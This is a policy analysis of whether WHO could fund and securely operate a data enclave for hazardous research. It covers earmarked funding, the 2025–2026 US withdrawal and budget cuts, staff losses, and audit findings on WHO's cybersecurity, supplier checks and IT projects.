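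The Secretariat calls the underfunded units "pockets of poverty". It cannot fund them from surpluses elsewhere because donors have specified where their money goes. These restrictions also affect salaries. Headquarters as a whole had 120 per cent of its approved budget, yet it expected to end 2025 about $159 million short of what it needed to pay staff. In October 2026, Tedros said that WHO had secured 95 per cent of the resources for the current biennium but still spoke of pockets of poverty, according to Anews' *Eastern Mediterranean hardest hit by attacks on healthcare, funding cuts* (2026).

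Reliance on a few donors makes the problem worse. Ten contributors supplied 60 per cent of the money for the 2024–2025 base budget, and some programmes depended largely on a single contributor. The United States had financed about half of WHO's tuberculosis programmes and provided 75 per cent of the funding for its work on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. An enclave would probably start with one or two funders and have the same weakness. A sole funder could also influence the rules by threatening to leave if the enclave turned away its scientists.

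The WHO goal for 2024–2025 that came closest to an enclave was stronger "country capacity in data and innovation", which had 76 per cent of the money budgeted for it. It received the third-largest share of flexible money among the technical goals, partly because member states gave it priority and partly because outside partners were less interested in paying for it. WHO is evidently willing to spend its own money on data work, but donors may not be eager to pay for an enclave's computing after the launch.

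The internal auditor found a shortage of resources in WHO's Science Division, which matters more directly for an enclave's rules. The division, created in 2019, works on norms, standards and research at headquarters. WHO's *Report of the Internal Auditor* (2025) rates its performance "partially satisfactory", with some improvement required, the second-best of four grades. One of the two high risks was that the division had too few resources to deliver some planned priority products. The auditor warned that this undermined WHO's "unique normative function" of setting norms and standards.

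The auditor's summary does not explain the shortage, so earmarking is only a plausible cause. But writing rules costs far less than running computers. If WHO struggles to pay for standards it has already made a priority, it would need firm funding commitments before taking on a service that must be staffed day and night.

### What a decade of operation requires

Over ten years, or five WHO budgets, the operator would replace most of the hardware at least once and install security updates every few weeks, sometimes within hours of their release. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people once holidays and illness are counted. None of them can be a scientist who works there only when a grant is available.

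Short grants lead to short contracts, which increase staff turnover, and turnover is a security problem in an enclave. Engineers who leave know how the defences work, and their replacements need vetting and training before working on sensitive systems. WHO argues that longer-term, predictable funding helps it retain talent and keep a stable workforce. By its own count, only 13 per cent of its financing in 2022–2023 came from fully predictable sources.

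In 2024, WHO's internal audit and investigation office, a permanent and confidential service, received its money in instalments, which disrupted investigations and delayed contracts with outside investigators. Funding was only part of the problem, because a recruitment freeze that followed a new staff mobility policy also kept 13 of the office's 20 investigation posts vacant all year. The office relied mainly on outside personnel, and over the biennium its investigative workforce fell from about 37 people to 12 full-time-equivalent consultants and 10 people handling intake and preliminary reviews.

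Such funding gaps would be a serious problem for an enclave. If WHO runs short of money for a guideline, governments get it late, but a shortfall at an enclave would leave dangerous data on the servers and known flaws unrepaired. A half-funded enclave could therefore be worse than none, because it would gather hazardous material in one place and guard it poorly.

An enclave would also use services that its own grant might not fully cover, such as WHO's lawyers, recruiters and procurement staff. Flexible money pays for almost all of WHO's leadership and administration, and the Secretariat is trying to limit their growth. According to *WHA79*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the European Union told the Assembly in May 2026 that it supports "full cost recovery", which in practice would mean charging projects for everything they use. This would make an enclave look more expensive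 to a donor, but the price would be closer to the actual cost.

### Why donors earmark

Donors have good reasons to earmark. The same audit of the Science Division found that WHO had reported only 17 per cent of the technical products planned for 2022–2023 as complete by the end of 2023, yet WHO rated its own delivery of such products 3.5 out of 4 on average. A finance ministry that sees both figures will want its own milestones and the right to stop paying. A donor funding an enclave could make each payment depend on an outside security test, which would give WHO a strong reason to pass.

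Earmarked money can also start new work quickly. WHO has usually committed its flexible money well in advance, whereas a foundation could pay for a pilot as soon as the agreement is signed and the budget has room for it. Some member states also doubt that WHO distributes flexible money well. Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* reports that delegates from the Americas complained in 2025 that their region always gets the smallest share.

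Flexible money might be less secure for an enclave than earmarked money. WHO set aside about $100 million, almost half of the first fee increase, for a basic presence in its country offices. An enclave for a few hundred specialists would have to compete with those offices and with emergency preparedness. Unless a donor had earmarked the enclave's allotment, a Director-General could move it to an Ebola outbreak, which is an intended use of flexible money.

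The case for flexible money is strongest for WHO as a whole, because thousands of grants that are each reasonable add up to a budget that matches nobody's priorities. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the Secretariat urged countries at the May 2026 World Health Assembly to concentrate on essential mandates and stop pulling WHO in other directions through earmarked funding. The EU accepted in its statement to the Assembly that member states are partly responsible for the balance between flexible and earmarked money.

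For a single service like an enclave, how long the funding is committed matters more than whether it is earmarked. A ten-year grant that can be spent on salaries, repairs and orderly closure would protect the enclave better than flexible money that WHO reallocates every two years. The usual earmarked grant, which pays for a project and then ends, would suit a pilot but could not support a permanent operator.

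### The fee decision of May 2027

Members have not yet approved the next increase, for 2028–2029. The Secretariat planned to present it to the regional committees in the autumn of 2026, ahead of a formal decision by the Assembly in May 2027. At the Eastern Mediterranean committee's meeting in Cairo in October, Tedros asked ministers to support the increase.

The 2022 agreement does not guarantee the outcome of the 2027 vote. Several states that had accepted the principle still had reservations about the second increase, and China threatened to oppose it, before the Assembly approved it without objection. The 2027 vote will coincide with the choice of a new Director-General. Budi, one of the seven original candidates, wants fees to exceed half of the budget, but he would first review what WHO does and get countries to agree on it. He favours spending larger sums on fewer projects, which could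 help an enclave or rule it out.

Two more increases would follow, to be decided in 2029 and 2031, according to the timetable in Infobae's *Tedros pide a los Estados miembros cumplir con los aumentos pendientes* (2026). Both increases so far took effect the year after the vote. If that pattern holds, the last one would begin in 2032, after the 2030–2031 target date.

The remaining increases would also have to be large. Half of a $4.2 billion base budget is $2.1 billion, about twice what members other than the United States are due to pay for 2026–2027. Split evenly among more than 190 members, an extra $1 billion per biennium is over $2 million a year each, and large economies would pay far more than the average. Budi gave AFP a much lower figure, saying that reaching 50 per cent would cost each country tens of thousands of dollars.

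If the Assembly approves the next increase, the money will start to arrive in 2028. Offices and programmes that are already short of money will have priority, and an enclave, which no WHO budget yet includes, would have to compete with them for funding.

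## The United States withdrawal and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

The United States, WHO's largest donor, stopped paying long before the planned fee increases could replace its money. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14155, which began the country's withdrawal. He told officials to pause payments to WHO, recall the government staff working there and stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. Trump had first started a withdrawal in July 2020, but President Joe Biden reversed it in January 2021, before it took effect.

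WHO began cutting costs within three days. Tedros told staff in a memo of 23 January 2025 that WHO would halt recruitment and sharply reduce travel, the South African news site Daily Maverick reported. The United States then supplied about 18 per cent of WHO's funding.

The one-year notice ran out on 22 January 2026. By then, according to a fact sheet from the US health department, HHS, the government had ended all its funding, recalled its staff and contractors from WHO offices worldwide, and left WHO's committees and technical working groups. An enclave would therefore start without official American help in writing its rules, unless the government made an exception. Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, reports that it made one in 2025, when American government scientists joined WHO's consultation on the seasonal flu vaccine, and that a senior health official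 thought they might join again in 2026.

### Washington's reasons and WHO's answer

HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives three reasons for leaving: WHO mishandled the Covid-19 pandemic, failed to adopt urgent reforms, and could not show that it was independent of its members' political influence. It says WHO was too slow to declare an emergency, praised China's response despite evidence that China was underreporting cases, played down the risk from infected people without symptoms, and was slow to admit that the virus spread through the air. HHS also objects that WHO's report on the origins of the virus ruled out a man-made one, even though China had withheld early genetic sequences and information about the Wuhan laboratories. Finally, it complains that the United States, one of 194 members, carried a disproportionate share of the cost.

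WHO answered two days later, in a statement summarised in UN News' *US withdrawal from WHO ‘risks global safety’, agency says in detailed rebuttal* (2026). WHO says it asked China for information as soon as it heard of the first cases, on 31 December 2019, and had alerted the world by the time China reported the first death on 11 January. When Tedros declared an international emergency on 30 January, there were fewer than 100 known cases and no deaths outside China. WHO denies that hostile nations drive its agenda, calls itself impartial, and says it has strengthened its work in response to several reviews of the pandemic. It concedes that "no organization or government got everything right".

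Much of this disagreement is about judgement, because both accounts of January 2020 could have the dates right and still differ on whether WHO acted soon enough. Peter Singer, a former senior adviser to Tedros whom Fletcher quotes, takes a position between the two. He thinks some of WHO's decisions appear to have damaged trust even where the science supported them, and he wants WHO to have people argue against its decisions during a crisis.

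A government that believes WHO gives in to political pressure is unlikely to trust a WHO enclave with data on dangerous viruses, whether or not its belief is fair. The quarrel over China's missing sequences also suggests that any such enclave would be limited by WHO's weak authority over its members, since it can ask them for data but has little power to make them comply.

### Whether a member can leave while it owes money

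The United States owes WHO $130.3 million in fees for 2024, which the Biden administration left unpaid, and the same amount for 2025. Tedros reported the total, $260.6 million, to the Executive Board. The infectious-disease news service CIDRAP instead gave $278 million in *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, and an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) gave a balance of more than $133 million, which is close to a single year's fee.

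WHO's constitution has no clause on withdrawal because its drafters wanted every country to belong. But when the US Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the United States met its financial obligations "in full for the organization's current fiscal year". The World Health Assembly accepted this condition, and no other member has one like it.

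According to Devex, the wording leaves open whether the "current" year is the year of the notice or the year of the departure, and whether the United States has to pay before it can leave. WHO's legal officer, Steven Solomon, says that only member states can settle such matters, and *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes him calling the exit an "open question". The United States considers the matter settled. The State Department said that it would pay nothing before leaving, and an administration official denied any duty to do so. In the Fortune story, Lawrence Gostin, an American specialist in health law, objects on separate grounds, arguing that the country joined through an act of Congress and needs another one to leave.

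Member states have mostly avoided the subject. Israel was the only one of the Executive Board's 34 members to speak about the American exit at its February 2026 meeting, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May the Assembly moved to suspend American voting rights by 2027 because of the unpaid fees, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. HHS describes the legal withdrawal as complete, but in July a notice on WHO's website still described it as "pending consideration". Until members decide, more unpaid fees could accumulate on paper, Health Policy Watch reported.

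WHO's budget no longer depends on whether the United States pays. In February 2025 WHO proposed what it called the "78% model", which leaves out the American share of members' fees (22 per cent) and does not spread it among the other members. Any American payment would therefore be extra income.

Argentina also announced its departure in February 2025, but it never reserved a right to leave. It argues that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal on reasonable notice when a treaty does not mention withdrawal. Tedros advised members not to accept this. Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the Executive Board nevertheless adopted a draft decision that Argentina wrote and Israel co-sponsored. In May the Assembly agreed on a compromise text and "took note" of Argentina's notification, according to WHO's *Member States establish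 joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Argentina's draft fee for 2026 was only $3.4 million, so its departure matters mainly as a precedent.

The Soviet Union and six of its allies announced their withdrawal from WHO in 1949 and 1950. All had returned by 1956, and WHO accepted a symbolic payment for the missing years. An enclave could easily outlast a dispute of that length, so its agreements would have to settle in advance what happens to a country's data and its scientists' accounts while its membership is in doubt.

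### A smaller budget and a smaller staff

In recent years the United States had paid WHO an average of $111 million a year in fees and $570 million a year in voluntary contributions, according to HHS. About five-sixths of the money was voluntary, and the dispute over the 1948 condition concerns only the fees. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business news service, put the resulting gap in WHO's 2025 budget at $600 million.

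WHO originally planned a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–2027. In May 2025 the Assembly adopted one of $4.2 billion, 21 per cent less than planned and about 15 per cent less than the 2024–2025 budget. The 15 per cent figure is the better measure of what WHO had to give up.

The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists a cut of 23 per cent for headquarters in Geneva, where an enclave's managers would probably work, and cuts of 14 or 15 per cent for each of the six regions. The same table has a new line of $140 million for "global technical centres". If that money was previously part of the headquarters budget, the like-for-like cut there was about 14 per cent, similar to the cuts in the regions.

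WHO had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025, according to Reuters figures repeated by a Taiwanese news site (林, 2026, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*). Sassmannshausen reports, from a document prepared for the Assembly, that 2,507 people had left by 13 March 2026, which is more than a quarter of the original number before counting new staff.

WHO abolished the posts of 1,232 of these people. The other 1,275 left in other ways. Tedros had earlier said that staff were leaving through retirement, voluntary early retirement and moves elsewhere. Managers choose which posts to abolish but have much less control over who retires early or finds another job. Security engineers and data specialists can usually find work outside the UN, so WHO may have lost some it wanted to keep.

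The published totals do not show how many of the departing staff worked in computing, data or science. The Taiwanese report, citing the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, says that headquarters merged its 76 departments into 34. But staff can stay on when their departments merge, so this figure gives little idea of which skills WHO has lost. Anyone considering WHO as a host should ask for a list of its security, data and computing posts in January 2025 and today, with vacancies marked.

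WHO's African regional office froze vacant posts, cut its team leads from 49 to 33, and delayed replacing hardware. It warned that the changes could weaken institutional memory, especially in technical areas that had lost staff. An enclave cannot delay replacing hardware for long, because manufacturers eventually stop issuing security updates for old equipment, though the delay is a sensible way for an office to save money.

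WHO has continued its digital work. It introduced AI systems to help detect outbreaks during 2025, the worst year of the cuts, Mishra reports in the UN News article *Global health systems ‘at risk’ as funding cuts bite, warns WHO*.

### Why the published funding gaps differ

Reported funding gaps for WHO's reduced 2026–2027 budget range from $420 million to $1.65 billion, partly because the gap has shrunk over time and partly because the reports measure different things.

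| Date | Reported gap | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $1.65 billion | Base budget, probably before new pledges | Anderson |
| May 2025 | $1.5 billion | Base budget, probably after new pledges | Anderson |
| January 2026 | $1 billion | Planned spending, probably including emergencies | Fletcher |
| February 2026 | 15%, or about $630 million | Base budget | Mishra |
| May 2026 | $420 million | Base budget | Sassmannshausen |
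| May 2026 | $553 million | Emergency operations | Sassmannshausen |

Countries pledged $170 million at the Assembly of May 2025, which would explain the two figures for that month. A year later, the gaps in the base and emergency budgets totalled $973 million, or about 16 per cent of the full $6.2 billion budget. This is probably why Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, cited a gap of 15 per cent at a meeting where others cited 10 per cent.

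The funding gap shrank partly because WHO planned to do less. If it had kept its original $5.3 billion plan, the gap would have been about $1.5 billion instead of $420 million. WHO also raised more money, and the amount it had or expected for its base budget rose from about $2.6 billion in May 2025 to $3.8 billion in May 2026.

If the 95 per cent funding figure that Tedros gave in October 2026 refers to the base budget, WHO still lacks about $210 million. The percentage is nearly as high as in the previous biennium, but the budget is smaller, so WHO has almost $800 million less for its core work.

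Some of the expected money may also arrive late or never. Sassmannshausen reports that WHO was collecting only about 70 per cent of its fees and that more than $184 million was unpaid for 2025 alone. The American fee probably accounts for $130 million of that. If so, the other members paid nearly 90 per cent of what they owed, and the collection rate should improve now that WHO no longer budgets for the American share. Nine countries had already lost their votes over unpaid fees, and ten more could lose theirs in 2027.

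Emergency money has not recovered in the same way. WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies pays for the first days of an outbreak, before donors respond to an appeal. In May 2026 the fund held less than $20 million, the lowest amount in its history, against a target of $100 million. Maria Van Kerkhove, then acting head of WHO's epidemic and pandemic department, called it "dangerously low". In October, WHO still needed $633 million for emergencies in the Eastern Mediterranean alone, according to Radio Generation's *Health funding cuts threaten millions across Eastern Mediterranean, WHO warns* (2026).

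### Who has replaced the American money

China made the largest public pledge. At the World Health Assembly in May 2025, Vice Premier Liu Guozhong promised $500 million over five years. This averages $100 million a year, about a seventh of what the United States used to pay each year.

Much of China's pledge may not be extra money. China's compulsory fee was due to rise from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026, according to WHO's draft calculations. A little under half of the rise came from the general fee increase, and the rest from China's larger share of the UN scale, which rose from 15 to 20 per cent. Over five years, the extra fees would come to about $250 million, or half of the pledge. Anderson reported that it was unclear whether China was counting them towards the pledge. If it was, the new voluntary money would come to about $50 million a year.

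There is little sign that China has paid the voluntary part. According to the Taiwanese report of October 2026, nobody had found a record of any specific payment 17 months after the announcement. The report is second-hand, Taiwan has its own quarrels with Beijing and WHO, and China could have paid without a public record. But other evidence supports the report. In a June *South China Morning Post* article, *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?*, Liu notes that China's voluntary donations stayed low in 2025. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, thinks China is unlikely to fill the major gaps, because it supports WHO mainly through its fees.

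By May 2025, more than 40 countries had become voluntary contributors to WHO for the first time, including Mongolia, Cambodia and several low-income countries. They broaden WHO's support, but most of them cannot give as much as the United States did.

WHO has also turned to existing donors. Its African office launched a campaign to raise $250 million in 250 days and had $137 million by July 2025. The donors included the Gates Foundation, the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Their money keeps programmes running, but it adds to WHO's reliance on a small group of large health funders.

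The United States has meanwhile directed health money through agreements with individual countries instead of WHO. Fletcher counts about 15 of these agreements, mostly in Africa, worth an estimated $16 billion. A funder seeking American support for an enclave would therefore face an administration that prefers to work with countries directly and lists biosecurity among the work it intends to lead outside WHO.

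### Stable at a smaller size

Tedros told the Executive Board in February 2026 that WHO had "reached a position of stability", as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*. He credited the increase in membership fees, without which he said WHO would have been "in a far worse situation". Surie Moon, who co-directs the Global Health Centre at the Geneva Graduate Institute, was more cautious in May. She told AFP, in a story carried by Hürriyet Daily News, that the situation was "still fragile" but that WHO had raised most of the money it needed.

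Tedros also wants a WHO that no longer depends on "a handful of donors", but the evidence of progress is mixed. WHO has stopped depending on the United States, and no other government now gives nearly as much as the United States did. But its fee income has become more concentrated. China owes about 26 per cent of the fees WHO expects to collect in 2026, whereas the United States used to owe 22 per cent. China cannot attach conditions to a fee, but it could pay late, and the American arrears show how little WHO can do about late payment. The best test of whether WHO has become less dependent would be whether its ten largest contributors supply less than 60 per cent of the 2026–2027 base budget, their share in the previous biennium.

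Others put more weight on what WHO has lost. At the Assembly of May 2026, Panama's delegate warned that the departures could compromise WHO's ability to operate, particularly in individual countries. Botswana, speaking for 47 African states, asked WHO to protect its expertise and institutional memory. The committee that oversees WHO's emergency work compared the cuts with those after the 2008 financial crisis, when WHO also gave emergency teams a lower priority and, in the committee's view, people died as a result. Raul Thomas, the Assistant Director-General for business operations, said that people still expected the same results from fewer staff. Panama pointed to a rise in requests for psychological support.

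These are mostly warnings rather than measured effects. WHO helped countries respond to hundreds of health emergencies in 2025, and its critics did not point to a response that failed for lack of staff. Still, an organisation that loses a quarter of its staff in little more than a year probably loses some of its expertise too.

Tedros is probably right about WHO's finances, but his critics are probably right about its capacity, since WHO balanced its budget largely by shrinking. An enclave's funder need not worry much that WHO will run out of cash next year. The greater risk is that WHO would assign the project to staff who are already doing the work of colleagues who have left.

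### Notice periods and reserves

The one-year notice applied to membership and gave WHO almost no warning that payments would stop. Trump paused them on the day he signed the withdrawal order, when the US fee for 2024 was already overdue. WHO's main sanction against members that do not pay is to suspend their votes, which means little to a country that no longer considers itself a member. A grant agreement that promised an enclave a year's notice would offer just as little protection if the funder could stop paying during that year.

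WHO could not shrink as fast as its income did. The Assembly adopted the smaller budget four months after the executive order, and staff were still leaving more than a year after it. An enclave would be much smaller and could close sooner, but its staff would have to keep the defences running while they returned or destroyed the data, closed accounts and dealt with data owners in many countries. The money for this work has to be set aside before the funder leaves.

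The Contingency Fund for Emergencies shows how a reserve can fail. WHO continues to draw on it for outbreaks when donors are cutting back, so it is likely to run low when WHO can least afford to refill it. WHO should therefore keep an enclave's closing reserve in a separate account that it cannot use for outbreaks or other programmes, and should have the full amount before it accepts any hazardous dataset.

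## WHO's own record in cybersecurity and sensitive computing

Even with steady funding and a full closing reserve, an enclave would be only as safe as its host's computers. WHO has a track record in cybersecurity, but nearly all the published evidence concerns ordinary office computing, such as email, passwords and finance software. WHO's auditors have examined this work for years, and their main complaint is that WHO takes too long to fix weaknesses they have already pointed out.

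### The leaked passwords of 2020

In April 2020, thousands of email addresses and passwords belonging to people at WHO and others working on the Covid-19 pandemic appeared online. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *WHO*, Rita Katz of SITE Intelligence Group, which tracks extremists, said suspected neo-Nazi groups had posted them. The leak was allegedly part of a months-long harassment campaign against staff at WHO, the Gates Foundation, the US National Institutes of Health and other bodies.

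WHO confirmed that the list included 450 active WHO addresses and their passwords. It said the leak did not put its systems at risk because the data were not recent, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO reports fivefold increase in cyberattacks, urges vigilance*. But the leak did affect an older extranet, a private website used by current and retired staff and by partners. In response, WHO moved the affected systems to a more secure login method.

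Neither article gives any sign that anyone took health data. But the reassurance came from WHO itself, and neither article establishes when WHO learned of the leak or where the passwords came from. The extranet is the most relevant part for an enclave, because it was open to people outside WHO's current staff and nearly all of an enclave's users would be outsiders too. It was an old system, and apparently less well protected than WHO's main systems.

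One leak from six years ago is weak evidence about WHO's security today. Public reports are an unreliable record of what has happened since, because organisations do not always announce break-ins. WHO's security staff should have a log of incidents since 2020, and a funder should ask to read it, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

### What WHO says it has changed

WHO's *External and internal audit recommendations* (2023) lists improvements made by May 2023, including compulsory cybersecurity training, logins that need two proofs of identity, and a security operations centre, a team in the IT department that looks for and responds to security incidents. Staff periodically review who can use which systems and withdraw access when someone changes jobs or leaves. They also assess the risks of every new information system and track known weaknesses until they are fixed.

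These measures are sensible, and the second proof of identity directly addresses the problem of 2020, because a stolen password is much less useful without that proof. But management is describing its own work, and does not say how many systems each measure covers or whether the centre has staff on duty at night.

The process for withdrawing access has since had a severe test, because more than 2,500 people left WHO between January 2025 and March 2026. A funder could learn how well it worked by asking how many of those people's accounts were still open a day after they left.

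### How the auditors grade WHO

WHO has an internal audit office that reports to the Director-General and publishes a summary every year. Member states also appoint an external auditor, usually a country's national audit office. India's audit office held the post from 2020 to 2023.

The internal auditor gives each audit one of four grades, from best to worst: "satisfactory", "partially satisfactory" with some improvement needed, "partially satisfactory" with major improvement needed, and "unsatisfactory".

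WHO's internal auditor graded 12 audits for 2024, giving ten the second grade and two the third. These grades are too coarse for judging an enclave's host, since most units get the same one and a unit can get it despite a serious gap in one area. The auditor therefore also rates the "residual risk" of each problem, the danger that remains despite existing safeguards.

The follow-up to each audit is more informative than the grade. The auditor makes recommendations, agrees a date for each with the managers responsible, and reports how many they have carried out. The target is to deal with all the recommendations and close the audit within about 16 months.

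### Five audits of WHO's technology

Five audits of computing and data at headquarters were still open on 7 February 2025:

| Subject of the audit | Final report | Recommendations | Closed | Overdue | Overdue with high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and privileged access | September 2021 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Repair of known cybersecurity weaknesses | June 2022 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Data governance in the data division | June 2023 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
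| Risks from outside IT suppliers | December 2023 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Security operations centre | April 2024 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The remaining four recommendations were not yet due. The auditor's annual summary does not give the overall grades of these audits.

The first row, on privileged access, is the most worrying. "Privileged access" means the accounts administrators use to install software, change settings and open other people's files. Someone who misused such an account in an enclave could copy the data and perhaps erase the record of the copying. More than three years after the audit, two-thirds of its recommendations were still open, and WHO had closed only one in the past year.

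The auditor says progress on the first two audits depended on WHO acquiring certain technology. This suggests a funding or purchasing problem rather than indifference, but the weaknesses last just as long whatever the cause. The newest audit, of the security operations centre, is less concerning because most of its recommendations were not yet due and neither of the two overdue ones was high-risk.

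WHO was slower to fix its central technology than most other things its auditors reviewed. Of the 44 recommendations in the table, 31 (70 per cent) were overdue, compared with 33 per cent across all of WHO's open audits. The five audits in the table also accounted for nine of WHO's 37 overdue high-risk recommendations.

The published summary does not describe the individual recommendations. This is reasonable while the weaknesses remain, but it makes their severity hard to judge from outside. WHO may have dealt with the urgent recommendations first, although the five high-risk items in the password audit suggest that it had not finished them.

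The 19 audits that WHO closed in the year to February 2025 had taken 26 months on average. It closed an audit of IT operations in its Eastern Mediterranean region in January 2025, 44 months after the auditor's report. Such delays may be tolerable when the fix is a change to a purchasing rule, but an enclave sometimes has to install a security update within hours.

The auditor's results from WHO's country offices are better. In 28 audits from 2022 to 2024, 80 per cent of the controls tested on IT and the main management system worked, against 67 per cent of all controls. Only one area did better. The results ranged by region from 96 per cent in the Eastern Mediterranean to 56 per cent in South-East Asia. Routine IT is therefore one of WHO's stronger areas. Its weaknesses seem to lie in the harder controls at the centre, which an enclave would need most.

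### Signs of improvement since February 2025

On 5 June 2026, WHO's *Internal Audit Dashboard* showed 16 high-risk and 64 medium-risk recommendations open and overdue. The high-risk count was down from 37 in February 2025. The dashboard does not divide recommendations by subject, so the 16 could include anywhere from none to all of the nine high-risk technology items.

A funder can learn more from documents WHO has since published, starting with the internal auditor's report to the 2026 Assembly (document A79/18). WHO's *List of internal audit reports 2025* (2026) gives the grade and closing date of each audit in that year's plan. The grade for the governance of WHO's digital projects, which the auditor had planned to examine in 2025, would be especially relevant.

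WHO has also been slow to follow up external audits. The *Report of the External Auditor* (2021) counted 32 earlier recommendations still outstanding at the end of 2020, of which WHO had implemented only one. By May 2023 it had implemented 40 of the 87 external recommendations it was tracking. Most of these concerned finance and management, so they are evidence of how WHO responds to audits in general rather than of its computer security.

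The same delay affects the Science Division, whose staff might help write an enclave's rules. The internal auditor made 22 recommendations to the division in July 2024. Seven months later, all 22 were overdue and the division had not started on any of them.

### Keeping systems running in a crisis

An enclave has to stay secure through power cuts, strikes and pandemics. In 2014 the heads of the UN agencies approved a common system for keeping their organisations working through a crisis, and WHO accepted it. Ten years later, WHO's internal auditor found "no significant progress" towards a coherent version. WHO had plans to continue its essential work in an emergency, but the other parts of the system mostly operated separately. The auditor recommended a single framework with clear responsibilities at headquarters, in the regions and in countries. This was only advice, and the audit office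 does not usually check whether managers have followed it.

WHO has sometimes done better in practice than its plans suggest. In March 2020 most headquarters staff began working from home, and WHO's internal auditor reported that the technology worked, although he recommended further effort on its security. The same year, he found controls in the administration of the European regional office satisfactory overall, but the office needed to update its continuity plan and formally review who had access to the main management system.

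An enclave could not rely on home working in the same way. Administrators who handle the most dangerous material would need to work in a secure room, so the host would need either a second site or enough administrators living near the first.

### Checking people

The auditors have found gaps in WHO's ordinary checks on the experts and consultants it works with. WHO's Philippines office had not followed the rules on background checks, conflicts of interest and confidentiality for experts, and its Azerbaijan office had hired consultants without checking their references. An earlier audit, which WHO reported in 2021, found that the headquarters division on antimicrobial resistance had not always sent research involving human participants to WHO's ethics committee.

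These are a few offices out of many, and hiring a health consultant is much less risky than admitting someone to an enclave. Still, WHO already had rules for these checks, and its staff had not followed them. An enclave would have to apply stricter rules to every user.

The auditor traced 27 per cent of its 2024 recommendations to country and regional offices mainly to staff not knowing the policy well enough. The next most common cause was a shortage of staff or money, at 23 per cent, up from 13 per cent in 2023. The large job cuts of 2025 came after that increase and are unlikely to have eased the shortage.

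Recent internal investigations also confirmed that one WHO staff member had improperly disclosed information about a purchase and that another had broken the confidentiality of an investigation. WHO gave each a written censure. Most large organisations have cases like these, and WHO deserves credit for publishing them. In an enclave, though, someone who leaked information should lose access at once, before any disciplinary process begins.

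### Checking suppliers

WHO would probably buy much of an enclave from outside companies, and its record with suppliers is mixed at best. In the country offices audited from 2022 to 2024, only 41 per cent of the controls on managing suppliers worked, the second-lowest result of 18 areas. In Syria, WHO's auditor found a high risk in a project to provide an information system for six hospitals, because the country office had not properly checked what it was getting.

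Free technology also brings difficulties. WHO says that companies and other organisations gave it 34 donations in kind, worth $43.7 million, during the first months of the pandemic. About $17 million of this was goods, and the rest was services, often in technology. The auditor judged the arrangement worthwhile but wanted WHO to examine each offer more carefully before accepting it, including whether the technology would work with existing systems, whether WHO had anyone who could operate it, and whether it would need extra money.

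The auditor also wanted to stop donated work from starting without a signed agreement, or from leading to a paid contract without the usual competition. Both could happen with an enclave. A cloud company might well offer several years of free computing, and when that period ended, moving the data elsewhere could be difficult and risky. WHO should agree on the later price and the terms for leaving before it accepts such an offer.

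### The management software project

WHO's largest recent computing project went badly. The Business Management System (BMS) was meant to replace older software that WHO uses for staff records, payroll, finance and supplies. WHO began considering it in 2019 and planned to introduce it in five stages by the end of 2024.

By December 2024 the first three stages were in use, but the fourth, which contained the core functions, was not. WHO had planned to launch it early that year. In October 2024 the board in charge of the project accepted that it could not deliver the original plan and decided to keep the old system for some functions. By then WHO had increased the core budget twice, to $110.4 million, and had spent $107.4 million of it by the end of August. Two contingency funds brought the total to $133.2 million.

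The internal auditor mentions several causes. The software WHO chose was strong on staff records but weaker on finance, and the supplier did not find the solutions it had promised. The project team's way of working also required faster decisions than some WHO managers had expected.

The BMS is an imperfect comparison for an enclave because it had to serve almost every office and process in WHO, whereas an enclave would have a few hundred users and one main purpose. But WHO would again have to choose a supplier, explain exactly what it needed and decide quickly. Adopting an enclave system that another organisation already runs successfully would be safer than commissioning a new one.

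WHO can manage some large projects well. The first phase of its headquarters renovation in Geneva, a new building, met its original objectives and kept its costs under control, according to an audit WHO published in 2021. The auditor rated the project's controls satisfactory, the highest grade. The project may have gone well because builders and clients understand an office block much better than a new software system.

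### What WHO's other data systems hold

WHO also runs or sponsors several systems for health data. Tedros included an AI-supported Global Health Data Hub and the WHO Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin in his list of achievements for the 2026 World Health Assembly, according to APA News' *WHO chief calls for new global health architecture amid crisis*.

These show that WHO can bring together data from many countries, but they have a different purpose from an enclave. A health statistics platform succeeds when more people use and copy its data. The data division's unfinished work on governance also matters, because governance includes deciding who is responsible for a dataset and who may use it. As of February 2025, WHO had not closed any of the auditor's seven recommendations on data governance.

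WHO's outbreak-detection platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, gathers public material, such as news reports, that may contain early signs of an outbreak. The analysis may be sensitive, but there is little reason to stop users from copying the public material itself.

WHO's digital health certificate network lets one country check that a vaccination certificate from another is genuine. It depends on strong cryptography and trust between governments, both of which an enclave would need. However, the network checks digital signatures while governments keep the health records, so it gives WHO experience with common technical rules but little experience guarding the data.

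The Berlin hub is harder to classify because it is a centre for people and projects as well as technology. It could be a good base for some of an enclave's scientific staff. But an office's location does not show who runs the servers, so a funder should ask WHO for each system's operator, security contact and date of last outside test.

### Graphics processors, model weights and output checking

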